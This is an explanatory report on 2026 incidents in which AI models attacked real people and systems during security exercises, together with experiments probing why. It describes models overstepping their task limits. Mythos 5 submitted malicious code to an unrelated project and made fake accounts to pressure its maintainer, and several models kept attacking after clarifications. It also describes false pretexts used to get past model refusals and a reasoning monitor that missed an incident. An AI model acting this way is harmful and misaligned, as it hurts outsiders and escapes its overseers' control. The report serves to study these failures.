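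## Evidence from real incidents

In July 2026, a leading model acted on a wrong reading of its situation in ways that affected real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, then tested experimentally how much contrary evidence would have stopped the model.

### A test that reached a real person

AISI was measuring how well models can attack computer networks. Each model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, an exercise called a capture-the-flag challenge. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, explains that the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous operations. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these 10 runs were among the 43 involving Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of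 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer caught the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

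The model had been told accurately that it was in a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. Its mistake was to apply that frame to the maintainer as well. A configuration error contributed, because the instructions in some runs ruled out the intended solution. But AISI notes that the model also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

### Editing the model's notes

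When a task's text grows too long for a model to process at once, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used this step to test what the model would do with better information. They took a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. In every version, they replaced misleading words, for example changing "personas" to "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications.

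Some clarifications were indirect, such as a note that the model had found the account only by searching for words related to the exercise's theme. Others were direct statements that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that an attack would affect real people.

The researchers then either let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. During the resumed task, a simulator supplied the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran the resumed task 25 times at each of nine clarification counts, from zero to 16.

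After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted preparing a harmful action as continuing, so not every run ended in an attempt. When they added a section telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 30%.

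The recovery formula from the start of this report gives a sense of the difference. The clarifications left the attack rate unchanged, so recovery from the facts alone was about zero. If we assume that Mythos 5 would never attack a stranger's project outside such an exercise, recovery with the explicit instruction was

(100 − 12) / (100 − 0) = 0.88.

The clarifications had already identified the maintainer as real and out of scope, so the instruction mainly added a command. It also appeared under its own heading at the end of the summary, and this late position may have helped, as it did for the refusal example that stopped many-shot attacks.

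The model processed the edited summary from scratch, so internal states left over from the original run can't explain why it persisted. However, the summary still listed the attack among the next steps. Removing that plan while keeping the clarifications would show how much of the persistence came from the model following its own notes.

Even the models that stopped attacking usually did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer, although the summary they were given described those actions.

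### The gap between answers and actions

Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models, including Mythos 5, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often described the attack as harmful and carried it out anyway. Only Opus 5.5 did not attack. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

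The gap may exist partly because a question prompts the model to consider an issue it otherwise wouldn't. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The researchers also asked their questions separately from the resumed task, so the model didn't have its answer in context when it attacked. Including that answer might reduce the attacks, since a similar step helped GPT-4o stay in character. However, some models write that a request is harmful and still comply.

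Mythos 5's answers also got worse as the attack went on. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, and the model became more likely to say that the person was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to be the reason. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed the results of Mythos 5's commands and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and supported a link in one.

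This looks like digging-in, which researchers have struggled to find in people's reading times. But the model was also acting, and each turn added more of its own work on the attack to the text it was reading. The cause could be that accumulated work rather than the time spent holding the interpretation.

### Failed revision or motivated reasoning?

If Mythos 5 attacked because it decided too early that everyone in the exercise was simulated, it failed to revise an early reading. Järviniemi and colleagues favour another explanation, motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches conclusions that let it finish its task.

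They base this partly on the arguments Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human developers use such files too. How much a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than the other:

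odds after = odds before × P(evidence | simulated) / P(evidence | real)

If the file is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds shouldn't change, no matter how many such facts there are. Even odds of 9 to 1 that the person was simulated wouldn't make the attack acceptable, because there would still be a 10% chance of attacking someone real.

Another argument was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, and so turns a rule that should have stopped the attack into a reason to think it was allowed.

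The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. But a model that was merely stuck on the idea that it was in an exercise would also make mistakes in one direction. And because the maintainer was real, bad arguments were always likely to favour the wrong answer.

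The unchanged attack rate is stronger evidence. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common. The model also broke rules that had nothing to do with whether anyone was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of the 10 runs with faulty instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the part of the network that those instructions had put off limits.

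Still, a model's answer in one run may not match the reading it acts on in another, so an entrenched frame could have played some part. A better test would use a task that gets harder if the model treats a person as simulated. A model stuck in the frame should keep treating the person as simulated, while one that reasons towards finishing the task should drop that reading. Järviniemi and colleagues also attribute the bias to training that rewards finishing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

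### Anthropic's other incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic reported similar incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. It said the models did so because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The prompts had falsely told the models they had no internet access, when a configuration error had left them connected. In September, after a closer study, Anthropic revised its explanation. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

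In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. To test its reasoning, Anthropic showed the result of each command to separate copies of the model without the surrounding text. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the copies judged the results to be from real systems 79% of the time, whereas the model recognised this in 1% of its actions during the incident. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task. This is consistent with an opening frame distorting how the model read later text, but equally consistent with motivated reasoning, because removing the context removed both the frame and the goal.

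When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is somewhat better than the result of AISI's experiment, where even direct statements that the target was real didn't stop the model, but the two sets of edits were different.

Other models in these incidents responded differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 significantly less likely to proceed. An internal research model first concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped at once. That run seems to show a clear revision, but the model usually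 continued attacking when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

### Do newer models revise better?

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it by permitted means. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave when they didn't.

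| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

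Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons, and GPT-5.5 might well attack if it were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, since most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for more text. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly recognised the simulation, stating that the results of its commands were fabricated. The attacks were still outside the scope of its task.

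Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack here, but both often continued when given the notes from the July incident, in which an attack was already under way. The comparison isn't exact, because preparation also counted as continuing, but it suggests that not starting an attack is easier for these models than stopping one. XenoSpectrum similarly reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, and that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

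The newer Claude models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. Mythos 5's reasoning considered whether it was in a test of alignment (whether it would act as its developers intended) in only 2% of runs, while later Claude models considered this much more often. AISI therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

Anthropic gives more credit to training, having found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In its own replication of the Python incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that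 Anthropic still called the AISI incident "a serious failure of alignment".

### False pretexts in reported misuse

People who misuse models often supply a false frame. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude's coding agent against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was carrying out defensive tests. They also divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic detected the campaign from the sustained activity, after the pretext had worked on the model.

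That same month, Google described a case in which its Gemini model at first declined to help a user find weaknesses in a compromised system. The user then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, and Gemini provided information that could help someone exploit the system. Gemini had replaced a correct reading of the request with a false one. A model that gave up its early reading more readily would be even easier to deceive in this way.

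Outside checks don't depend on the model's reading of the situation, unless they rely on the model's own account of it. AISI discovered its incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably catch behaviour like that seen in its own incidents. But one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Python incident because it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

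Published cases can't show how often false pretexts work. Suppose 1,000 people try one, the model refuses 900 and helps 100, and the developer later detects 20 of those 100. A report on the 20 cases would show only successes, although the pretext failed 90% of the time, and would leave out the other 80 people who got help. AISI's figure of 9 runs in 43 includes the runs in which nothing went wrong, but the runs combined open internet access, disabled filters and a very hard task, so the figure doesn't indicate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

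These cases also do not establish that the pretext caused the model to help. Claude might have carried out many of the small tasks in the espionage campaign without any story about defensive testing. Gemini's change of answer is stronger evidence because it followed a refusal, but models sometimes answer a request they have just declined when it is repeated. A developer could separate these causes by rerunning the recorded requests without the pretext, and again with a true statement that nobody had authorised the work.
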